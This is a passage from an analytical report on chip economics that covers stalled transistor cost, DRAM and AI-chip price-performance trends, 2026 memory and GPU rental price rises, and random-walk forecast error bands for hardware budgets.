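So cost per transistor at a given node depends on how many chips the buyer wants, and small buyers have good reason to stay on older nodes. The cost has not fallen much for large buyers either. Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, argued in 2014 that transistor cost had stopped falling at 28 nm. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Milind Shah of Google, which buys chips on a large scale, supported it at a 2023 industry conference. Shah said that the scaling of transistor cost had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen".

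A model from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives a similar result for one later step, from 7 nm to 5 nm. According to CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, the price of a wafer rose 82 percent, from $9,346 to $16,988. Higher density almost exactly offset this, so the price of a comparable large chip rose only from $233 to $238. SemiWiki, a chip industry website, disputes the capital costs behind these modelled prices, and the disagreement grows as the nodes get smaller.

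### The end of the two-year cycle

Intel fell behind the two-year timetable after 2014. It launched its 14 nm node that year but did not ship 10 nm processors in volume until late 2019, more than five years later. In 2015 it forecast that cost per transistor would fall by 41 percent at 10 nm. Over two years, that would have been 23 percent a year. If the forecast was right about the cost and wrong only about the date, the actual fall was 9.7 percent a year. A delay lowers the annual rate just as a smaller improvement does, so a planner should ask when the next node will arrive as well as how much it will reduce costs.

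In 2018 GlobalFoundries, one of four companies still developing leading-edge processor manufacturing, abandoned its 7 nm node, leaving Samsung, Intel and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. The head of GlobalFoundries said most of its customers had no plans to use 7 nm chips.

The cost of research helps to explain the shrinking field. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculated an equivalent number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip makers and equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. This number grew by almost 7 percent a year, doubling about every ten years. They treated the growth of density as steady. Some of the spending went on things other than density, which would make the estimate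 too high, but the return on research would look worse if measured by cost per transistor instead of density.

If each doubling needs more research than the last, companies can stay on a fixed schedule only if their research budgets keep growing. An industry whose sales grow more slowly than 7 percent a year in real terms must spend a rising share of its revenue on research, and eventually some firms will stop trying to stay on schedule.

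### Memory prices up to 2016

Memory chips are a useful check because they are close to a commodity and statisticians can compare products more easily. Flamm found that the dollar price index for Korean DRAM exports fell by 38 percent a year from early 2005 to late 2011, then rose by about 2 percent a year until late 2016. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from 2011 would have shown prices falling by 91 percent in five years. Prices instead rose by 12 percent, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 12.

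Market power may have contributed, since three companies had 80 to 90 percent of DRAM sales by 2011, but there was also a physical cause. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. *The Future of Memory* (2025) explains that etching these tall, narrow capacitors became so expensive that newer nodes made the cells smaller without making them cheaper. It describes DRAM's cost per byte as flat for more than a decade, although prices after 2016 need to be considered separately.

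Flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, did better. Its Korean export price fell by 27 percent a year in the first period and 13 percent in the second. Makers stopped shrinking the cells and began building them in vertical layers with existing equipment, because that had become the cheaper way to add bits.

### Wafers and transistors at 3 nm and 2 nm

TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in 2025. It rarely comments on its prices, which vary by customer, so public figures come from press reports, which disagree. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) gives $25,000 to $27,000 for a 3 nm wafer, while TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives about $20,000. Both put the increase from 3 nm to 2 nm at 10 to 20 percent, and TrendForce adds that an earlier rumour had put it above 50 percent.

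The calculation also needs the gain in density, for which TSMC publishes two figures. The N2P version of its 2 nm process fits 1.2 times as much logic (the circuits that calculate) into a given area as the N3E version of its 3 nm process. For a whole chip, the figure is 1.15 times. It is lower because, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node* explains, it assumes a chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analog circuits, and memory and analog circuits shrink less than logic. Dividing the rise in wafer price by the gain in density gives the change in price per transistor, assuming that the same share of chips work.

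| Rise in wafer price, 3 nm to 2 nm | Change per transistor, logic only | Change per transistor, whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8% | −4% |
| 20% | 0% | +4% |
| 50% | +25% | +30% |

If the two reports are right, a transistor costs about the same at 2 nm as at 3 nm. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* concludes instead that cost per transistor, after years of being nearly flat, now rises at 2 nm and at TSMC's next process, A16. The website Live in the Future also calculates an increase, from $0.97 per billion transistors to $1.18, but the whole increase comes from combining a low estimate for the 3 nm wafer ($20,000) with a high one for 2 nm ($30,000).

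The same website's figures are more useful over a longer period. They show the cost per billion transistors falling from $2.77 at 28 nm in 2011 to $0.97 at 3 nm in 2022, about 9 percent a year, whereas Google's figures show it staying flat. One likely reason for the gap is that published densities describe tightly packed logic, while real chips also contain a lot of memory and wiring. Even a 9 percent annual decline is less than half the old minimum of 20 percent.

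Prices at existing nodes have also started to rise. TrendForce (2025) relayed press reports that TSMC would raise prices for its 5 nm and newer processes by an average of 3 to 5 percent from January 2026, the first of four consecutive annual increases. For 2027, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* reports planned increases of 5 to 10 percent at 7 nm and below and up to 10 percent on older processes, plus a premium for customers who want extra capacity. A firm that keeps ordering the same chip would therefore pay more for it each year.

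Part of the increase in these prices is margin. Tom's Hardware gives TSMC's gross margin as 68 percent, so on average about a third of what customers pay covers the cost of production. Strong demand for AI chips lets TSMC charge more, and a fall in demand or more competition could reverse some of the rise. Rapidus, a new Japanese chip maker, plans to charge about $20,000 for a 2 nm wafer when it launches in 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*). Lower margins would reduce prices once but not bring back a yearly fall of 20 or 30 percent.

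### What people mean when they say the law continues

People who say that Moore's law has ended are usually talking about cost per transistor, while those who say it continues usually mean some other measure. The evidence on cost since 28 nm mostly supports the first group. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) warns that people in almost every field write more complex programs on the assumption that cheaper computing will make up for the added complexity.

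Some of them mean density. Transistors are still getting smaller, but slowly. TSMC lists N3E as having about 1.6 times the logic density of its 5 nm process, which dates from 2020. Multiplying that by the 1.2-fold gain at 2 nm and the gain of just over 1.2-fold that TSMC expects from its A14 process in 2028 gives about 2.3-fold in eight years. At that rate, logic density doubles every six or seven years. On-chip memory has shrunk less steadily. It barely shrank at 3 nm, but Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports that TSMC's 2 nm cells are about 17 percent smaller than those of N3E.

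Zhang proposes a compromise in which density keeps growing, but at a gradually declining rate. He fits the logarithm of density to t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. The idea is sensible, but growth slows too little on his curve. The slope falls by only 14 percent between 1975 and 2022, which would lengthen a two-year doubling time to 2.3 years, but Zhang puts the recent doubling time at more than three years.

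Others count the transistors in a finished product. Manufacturers can put several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, side by side or stacked in one package, and the count goes up even if no transistor gets smaller or cheaper. Packaging can still save money by raising the share of silicon that works. Suppose a wafer has an average of one defect per ten square centimetres, scattered at random. About 45 percent of chips with an area of eight square centimetres would have no defects, compared with 82 percent of chips a quarter of that size. Building the large product from four small chips, after testing each one, would cut its silicon cost by 45 percent, though the more complicated package would cost more. But a manufacturer can make that saving only once. Stacked flash is better evidence of continued progress, because each added layer puts more bits on the same area of wafer.

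A third group measures what the buyer gets. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) says that Moore's law today means, in practice, steady gains in performance per watt and per dollar. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) estimates the cost of computation, including new types of chip and cloud computing, and finds that it kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the fall slowed. The cost of computation can fall even when the cost per transistor is flat, because a designer can get more useful work out of the same number of transistors.

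AI chips are the clearest example. They leave out much of what a general-purpose processor needs and use the space for arithmetic units that work at the same time. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016, even though it costs six times as much. Programs benefit only if they can split their work into many parallel calculations and, often, use short number formats. For a rule about single-task speed, the 4.4-year doubling time is still the better starting point.

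## Prices of AI chips and memory since the mid-2010s

Most AI programs run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and were first designed to draw images. Estimates of how long their price-performance takes to double range from 1.7 years to almost five. Over a decade, the shorter time would produce a 59-fold gain and the longer one a fourfold gain.

### The estimates side by side

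AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the lowest price of computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. In 2022 Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPUs and found a faster rate. Both results are now out of date, since their data end in 2017 and 2021. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) gave a newer figure, which implies a doubling time of 2.6 years. The latest estimate comes from a 2026 series that weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, uses this estimate as its headline figure for AI chips.

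| Estimate | Sample | Period | Metric, per dollar | Doubling time in years | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, launch prices | Cheapest GPUs and similar chips | About a decade to 2017 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 3.0 to 4.8 | Range read off a chart |
| AI Impacts, benchmark | Near-cheapest of 50 good-value GPUs | To early 2017 | Benchmark score | 3.7 | None given |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 470 GPUs | 2006–21 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 (95%) |
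| Epoch AI, machine learning | 26 GPUs | 2006–21 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 (95%) |
| Epoch AI, best value each month | 57 GPUs | 2006–21 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 (95%) |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 24 AI chips | 2023–25 | Peak operations/s × bits per number | 1.7 | 1.4–2.3 (90%) |

Much of the gap between the 2017 and 2022 results comes from which chips each one followed. AI Impacts looked for the cheapest computing on sale, whereas the 2.46-year figure describes GPUs in general. When Epoch AI kept only the best-value chips of each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years, with an interval that overlaps the older range. The older data were also poor, because AI Impacts had to leave out many chips that had no published price. It also warned that rechecking only the results that looked unbelievable had probably favoured those it already found believable.

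The faster rate for machine-learning chips may reflect buyers' choices more than changes in the hardware. Epoch AI suggested that laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, and the difference from the full sample was not statistically significant. The 2026 series deliberately includes such shifts, so its average rises whenever buyers switch to better-value chips, even if no chip's price changes. The series is therefore useful for measuring what the industry's money buys, but it overstates the gain for a buyer who was already choosing the best-value chip.

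The estimated doubling time for performance per dollar can also depend on the number format. A 2019 estimate by Bergal, which Epoch AI cites, was 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers, 3.0 years for 16-bit numbers, and 1.8 years for 16-bit numbers on circuits that multiply and add in one step, though the last figure rests on only nine data points. Epoch's own sample gave 2.3 years for 16-bit numbers, with an interval from 1.7 to 3.6, which was too wide to establish a difference between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses only 32-bit numbers, which keeps the years comparable but leaves out the gains of programs that have moved to shorter formats.

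Price series differ in what they count and how they adjust for inflation. The 2026 series counts only the price of the chip or module and adjusts for consumer prices. Epoch AI's separate comparison of leading chips adds each chip's share of the cost of an eight-GPU server and adjusts for producer prices in the data industry. Neither includes electricity.

### How the 2026 series works

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them:

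performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip gets the same score for 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers as for 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A shorter format therefore raises the score only if speed increases by a larger factor than the bit length decreases.

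The result is the average performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending. The table compares two quarters, with the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. The shares and averages are calculated from Epoch's published figures.

| Chip | Share of spending, Q2 2024 | Performance per dollar, Q2 2024 | Share of spending, Q4 2025 | Performance per dollar, Q4 2025 |
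|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 70% | 0.89 | 1% | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 10% | 0.31 | – | – |
| Nvidia GB200 | – | – | 26% | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | – | – | 53% | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.5% | 4.21 | 2% | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | – | – | 3% | 5.88 |
| Others | 19% | 1.57 | 15% | 2.42 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.98** | | **2.33** |

From early 2023 to mid-2024, average performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year. The H100 accounted for most of the spending, and its price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. The GB200 and GB300, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, then rose from 20 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 percent a year later, and performance per dollar grew by roughly 100 percent a year.

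The headline rate of 49 percent comes from fitting a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, to a flat stretch and a steep one, so it doesn't match the growth in either. Growth from the first quarter to the last averaged about 40 percent a year. The 90 percent interval, from 36 to 66 percent, comes from resampling the same 12 quarters. Because they contain only one large change of generation, the interval gives little information about when the next one will arrive or how big it will be.

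The series also ends in 2025 and records only one price over the life of most chips, so it omits later discounts and surcharges and any price changes in 2026.

### Nvidia's margins

Most of the spending goes to Nvidia, whose relatively high margins pull down average performance per dollar. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay. Google and Amazon build chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch prices those at the production cost plus the manufacturing partner's smaller margin. On that basis the TPU v6e delivers two and a half times the GB300's performance per dollar, but an outside customer could not have bought one at that price.

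A change in what buyers purchase can move the average without any technical progress. If buyers had moved a tenth of their spending in late 2025 from the GB300 to the TPU v6e at Google's cost, the average would have risen by 15 percent. Some of this shift may happen, since Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to other companies, though Google will presumably add its own margin to the price.

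Competition could also raise performance per dollar by forcing Nvidia to cut its prices, but only until they reach the cost of making the chips. If a chip sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make, the seller can halve the price twice, doubling performance per dollar each time. Further gains would require a chip that is cheaper to make or performs better.

### Where the 37-fold gain came from

A longer comparison avoids some of the problems of a three-year series. According to Epoch AI, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and performs roughly 200 times as well, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. Over those nine years, cost-effectiveness also doubled every 1.7 years on average.

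Better manufacturing, shorter number formats and designs specialised for AI all made AI chips faster. The factor of 200 excludes the direct effect of shorter formats. A program that also moved from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could do four times as many operations again, or about 800 times as many in all, if its results stayed accurate enough.

Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* helps divide up the rest. It separates the trend in its title from the additional gains due to AI number formats and tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. It attributes the trend to more transistors and other manufacturing improvements, and to some specialised design. Doubling every 2.3 years for nine years gives a factor of about 15, which leaves a factor of about 13 for tensor cores and other design changes.

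This split is rough because it applies an average trend to one pair of chips. On this split, fifteen times the performance for 5.5 times the price is only 2.7 times the performance per dollar, a doubling about every six years. If the split is even approximately right, specialised design supplied most of the 37-fold gain.

Manufacturing gains can continue, but the cost per transistor is nearly flat, so a chip with more transistors costs almost proportionally more. Number formats have already been halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit. Specialised design has no such exact limit, but the largest step, from general-purpose circuits to dedicated ones, happens only once. If arithmetic units already fill half of a chip, giving them the whole chip would at most double their number and leave no room for the memory and wiring that supply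 their data. Designers may well find other improvements, but nobody can predict when.

Some buyers never got these gains. AI Impacts found that GPUs' performance per dollar on 64-bit numbers got markedly worse in the five years before 2017, apparently because makers were giving up 64-bit performance in favour of shorter formats. Epoch AI also noticed that newer GPUs were much slower at 64-bit than at 32-bit arithmetic. If the weather office's simulations need 64-bit numbers, it should not base its budget on the AI chip trend.

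### Memory prices since 2016

The price of DRAM, by contrast, moved in cycles after 2016, with peaks in 2018 and 2021 and a slump after each, around a cost per byte that was no longer falling much. In late 2025 the price began to climb far faster than forecasters expected. At the end of October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter price increase from 8 to 13 percent to 18 to 23 percent. Four weeks later, with the quarter more than half over, SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported that the forecast had reached 45 to 50 percent.

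These figures are for conventional DRAM and exclude high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. AI raised demand for both, so buyers with no interest in AI pay more too. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) explains that cloud companies had been buying memory mainly for AI servers, but began to expand their general-purpose servers as well when they moved from training AI models to running them for customers. Memory makers moved their best production lines to server products. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that this left phone makers with tight allocations, and that the supply for personal computers may shrink in 2027.

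Sources disagree about how steeply memory prices rose during 2026. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) relays reports that DRAM contract prices rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, with another 20 percent expected in the fourth. TrendForce forecast smaller increases. Its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) predicted 13 to 18 percent for the third quarter, from already record prices, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives its forecast for the fourth as 10 to 15 percent. For the third and fourth quarters combined, the figures Eastmoney relays imply an increase of about 68 percent, while TrendForce's forecasts imply 24 to 36 percent.

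DRAM prices are high on either account. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) forecast that DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, would cost about five times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Even if the price stayed flat in the second quarter and then rose only by the lower forecasts for the second half, it would be more than six times its early 2025 level by late 2026. As a rough check, the DRAM industry's revenue was $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) puts it at more than $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 3.6 times as much. Chip makers cannot expand their output that much in nine months, so most of the increase must come from higher prices.

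Yicai reports that long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, and TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) lists US cloud companies among the buyers with such agreements. A small buyer without one will probably pay more than the average price.

Forecasters expect the rise to slow in 2027, but not to reverse. TrendForce forecasts quarterly increases that shrink from 5 to 10 percent at the start of the year to 0 to 5 percent at the end, which compound to between 8 and 31 percent (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of the year. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) cites industry sources who expect the leading makers to deliver 30 to 50 percent less for two to three quarters.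 That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's view that shipments are still growing, unless the cuts fall mainly on buyers outside the server market. Given what happened to the forecasts of October 2025, a planner should not rely heavily on any of these forecasts.

Higher memory prices have not yet fully affected AI chips. Makers sell the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in these chips on annual contracts, so its price has lagged behind the market. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) predicts increases in 2027. TrendForce puts the price of the next generation, HBM4, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes. At those prices, a chip with 200 gigabytes (1,600 gigabits) would contain $4,800 to $8,800 worth of memory.

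### GPU rental prices

The price of renting computing power used to fall. AI Impacts recorded a drop in the hourly price of one cloud machine on a three-year contract, from $1.17 in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017. Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall similarly once Blackwell chips became common.

The price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to an index by SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. The main cause was demand for AI services, but higher memory prices contributed. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of components, and some operators then delayed or cancelled new installations, which left fewer machines to rent.

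Later figures for rental prices depend on the measure used. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction price of $2.74 an hour and a median advertised price of $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices by age of chip. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. Part of the rise in the newest group comes from a change in the chips it includes, because each month's median covers whatever providers list at the time, and Blackwell chips had barely gone on sale in October 2024.

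Following a single chip avoids that problem. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that the B200, a Blackwell chip, cost 28 percent more to rent at short notice in November 2026 than in May. Prices rose 22 percent for one-year contracts and 14 percent for two-year contracts. Longer contracts may have risen less because the parties expected the shortage to ease, and it may be easing already. In late 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. Even if rents fell for a few weeks, they could still be well above their May level.

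A renter who kept the same chip from late 2025 to late 2026 therefore paid more for the same computation. This is consistent with the best-known trend figure, which showed price-performance growing by 49 percent a year, because that figure tracks purchases of successively newer chips and ends in late 2025.

### When one component gets cheaper and another dearer

A planner should work out the cost of the whole machine from the share of each part. If memory makes up a share s of the cost, the new cost as a multiple of the old one is:

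(1 − s) ÷ gain in the performance per dollar of everything else + s × memory price ratio

If performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year for everything other than memory, which is a generous assumption, rising memory prices could still cancel the gain. They would have to rise by 132 percent in a year if memory is 20 percent of the cost, but by only 37 percent if memory is 47 percent of the cost. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory make up 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68 percent in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will grow by 50 percent in 2027. Together, these forecasts imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 percent.

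Memory slows the overall gain even if its price stays flat. Suppose memory starts at 20 percent of the cost and the performance per dollar of the rest improves by 49 percent a year. The total cost of a fixed amount of work falls by 26 percent in the first year but by only 12 percent in the sixth, because by then memory makes up about two-thirds of the cost. The machine's doubling time keeps getting longer even though neither component's trend has changed, so extrapolating from the first two or three years would overestimate later gains.

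The calculation somewhat overstates the damage because it assumes a fixed mix of parts, while real buyers can rewrite programs to use less memory or keep old modules longer. DRAM has also gone from shortage to glut many times, so the price rise of 2026 should not be extended for a decade. For a long-lived rule, it is safer to assume a flat memory price, with room for swings of several-fold in either direction, than to assume that either the old decline or the recent surge will continue. The weather office would need a separate price record for memory and would have to update the shares every year or so, because a part that doesn't get cheaper comes to dominate the bill.

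## Forecasting a hardware trend and its margin of error

The usual way to forecast a hardware price is to fit a straight line to its record on a logarithmic chart and extend the line. The central estimate may be reasonable, but the margin of error that comes with it is far too narrow. The model behind the line is:

y(s) = a + μs + e(s)

Here y(s) is the natural logarithm of the price in year s, a is the starting level, μ is the slope, and e(s) is that year's random deviation from the line. The deviations are independent, so even if this year's price is 30 percent above the line, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

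Hardware prices often stay off the line. When the 450 mm wafer failed to arrive, for example, chip makers did not get the expected saving back a year later. A random walk with drift allows for this by starting from the last price instead of the line:

y(s) = y(s − 1) + μ + n(s)

The drift μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the price, and it is negative if the price is falling. The shock n(s) is the unpredictable part of the year's change. It averages zero and has standard deviation K, called the volatility. Each shock moves every later price, so the error of a 20-year forecast includes the sum of 20 years of shocks.

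The two models give very different margins for a 20-year forecast based on 38 years of prices with random variation of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. The 95 percent band, which should contain the outcome 19 times in 20, extends a factor of 1.8 either side of the central estimate if the 0.24 is scatter around a line, but a factor of about 15 if it is the volatility of a random walk. A line fitted to that random walk would show more scatter than 0.24, but typically only enough to widen its band to a factor of about 2.5.

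### Farmer and Lafond's error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a random-walk forecast should be. The forecast itself is simple. Take the last price and continue the average yearly change. If m is the number of past yearly changes used and t is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error on the logarithmic scale, divided by the square of the estimated volatility, is:

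(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The t inside the second bracket comes from future shocks, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The t²/m term comes from estimating the drift from a limited record, since a small error in the yearly rate adds to the forecast error every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. The first fraction accounts for the volatility also being estimated. It is 2 when m is 5 and close to 1 for long records.

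The typical error of a 20-year forecast is 5.7 times the volatility when the forecast is based on 37 yearly changes, 7.2 times with 16 changes, and 14 times with five. The formula has no finite answer for three or fewer changes, so it can't be used with annual data from a series as short as the three-year record of AI chip prices.

To get a 95 percent band, multiply and divide the central estimate by:

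e^(c × K × √(t + t²/m))

The number c comes from Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.03 for 37 changes and 2.78 for five. It already allows for uncertainty in the volatility, so applying the fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) as well would count that uncertainty twice.

The estimated drift depends only on the first and last prices, because the average yearly change equals the total change divided by m. Suppose a ten-year record of memory prices ends at a peak six times the normal level. The peak raises the estimated drift by 0.18 a year, which multiplies a 20-year forecast by 36, on top of the sixfold error in the starting price. A fitted line is less sensitive to its endpoints, so it is a useful check on the drift, though not on the margin of error.

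### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, consumer goods and computer hardware, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. At each possible past date they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast costs for every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the recorded costs.

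The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon. The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that a bad year tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each year's new shock carry over into the next year's change. The term t + t²/m then becomes:

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

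A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well, but Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit those same errors, so the match is weaker evidence for the value than it seems. For long records and horizons, this θ multiplies the expected squared error by almost 1.9. The technologies' own estimates averaged only about 0.25, a value that Farmer and Lafond's tests rejected. For planning, 0.63 is still the safer choice because it reproduces the errors that forecasters would have made.

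Two other results matter for long-lived rules. Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window they examined in detail. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

The number 6,391 overstates the evidence, because the forecasts overlap and long records contribute far more of them than short ones. Going by the record lengths Farmer and Lafond list, 1,270 of the forecasts, a fifth of the total, are about the cost of American milk. The four hardware series (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes) supply about a sixth. Only nine technologies have records long enough to test a 20-year forecast, and 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon are about milk. Farmer and Lafond used simulations to allow for the overlap, and report that weighting each technology equally made no qualitative difference.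 The formula is well supported for horizons of a few years but much less so at 20 years, where only two of the nine technologies are computer hardware.

### Twenty-year forecasts for transistors and DRAM

Farmer and Lafond's estimates for transistors and DRAM can be put straight into the formula. The last two rows give 95 percent bands.

| | Transistors | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, μ | −0.50 | −0.45 |
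| Equivalent yearly fall in price | 39% | 36% |
| Volatility, K | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Yearly changes, m | 37 | 36 |
| Median fall over 20 years | 22,000-fold | 8,100-fold |
| Band, independent shocks | 1,500- to 330,000-fold | 110- to 600,000-fold |
| Band, θ = 0.63 | 560- to 870,000-fold | 23- to 2.8 million-fold |

The median 20-year forecast for transistors is e^(0.50 × 20), or about 22,000. The square root of 20 + 20²/37 is 5.55, and e^(2.03 × 0.24 × 5.55) is about 15, so the narrower band runs from a fifteenth of the median to 15 times the median. Each limit is about five and a half years of progress from the median. For DRAM the factor is 74, or almost ten years of progress, although its drift is nearly the same. Allowing for autocorrelation raises the factors to about 39 for transistors and 350 for DRAM.

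Later DRAM prices provide a test of these forecast bands. In Flamm's index of Korean export prices, the long fall ended in late 2011, and by late 2016 the price was 112 percent of its 2011 level. A band that assumed independent shocks, calculated in late 2011, would have had an upper limit of 66 percent, too low to include that price. The wider band, with an upper limit of 118 percent, would have just included it.

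That test uses the worst possible start date, because the price stopped falling immediately afterwards. A forecaster who started in early 2005 would have predicted a fall of about 200-fold by late 2016. The actual fall was about 22-fold, which would have been within even the narrower band, whose lower end was about ninefold.

The wide band fails a longer test starting in 2011. Its upper limit for late 2026 is one-seventh of the 2011 price. After years of nearly flat costs and the recent surge in prices, the real price was almost certainly far above that limit.

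### What the margin means for a budget

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Across their sample, volatility was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A planner with a short record can use this relationship to check whether an estimated volatility is suspiciously low.

Suppose the weather office has records of 15 yearly changes in its simulation costs, and that price-performance has doubled every two years. The drift is −0.35, and the relationship suggests a volatility of about 0.28. The median bill in year ten is $1 million, the amount parliament provided. With θ at 0.63, the 80 percent band runs from about $125,000 to $8 million, and the bill has about a one in three chance of exceeding $2 million.

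The forecast gives the median bill, but the average bill is higher because a bill can exceed the forecast by millions and fall below it by at most $1 million. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with standard deviation σ, the average bill is e^(σ²/2) times the median. Here σ is about 1.55, so the average bill would be about 3.3 times the median. A treasury that funded many such offices at the median would run out of money, even if its forecast of the trend were right.

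### Structural breaks and physical limits

A structural break changes the drift itself, whereas a shock moves the price once and leaves the later rate of progress as it was. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but their records contain several, so the hindcast errors include their effects. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. That may be true on average across 53 technologies, but transistor costs have since fallen much more slowly than the bands allowed. Live in the Future estimates that cost per transistor at the newest node fell only 2.9-fold between 2011 and 2022. Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors imply a median fall of 245-fold over 11 years, and the smallest fall within the wider band is 21-fold. The two series do not measure quite the same thing, but no plausible difference in definition would explain that gap.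 The band was narrow because the long record just before the rate changed had been steady, which produced a low volatility.

Choosing how much history to use is harder when the trend may break. If the drift never changes, a longer record is always better, and longer records did better on average in the hindcasts, but after a break the older data bias the forecast. The choice can change a forecast greatly. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reported that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years, but only tenfold every 10 to 16 years over the latest six to eight years. Extending the longer record for 20 years gives a 100,000-fold gain, while extending the shorter one gives a gain of between 18-fold and 100-fold.

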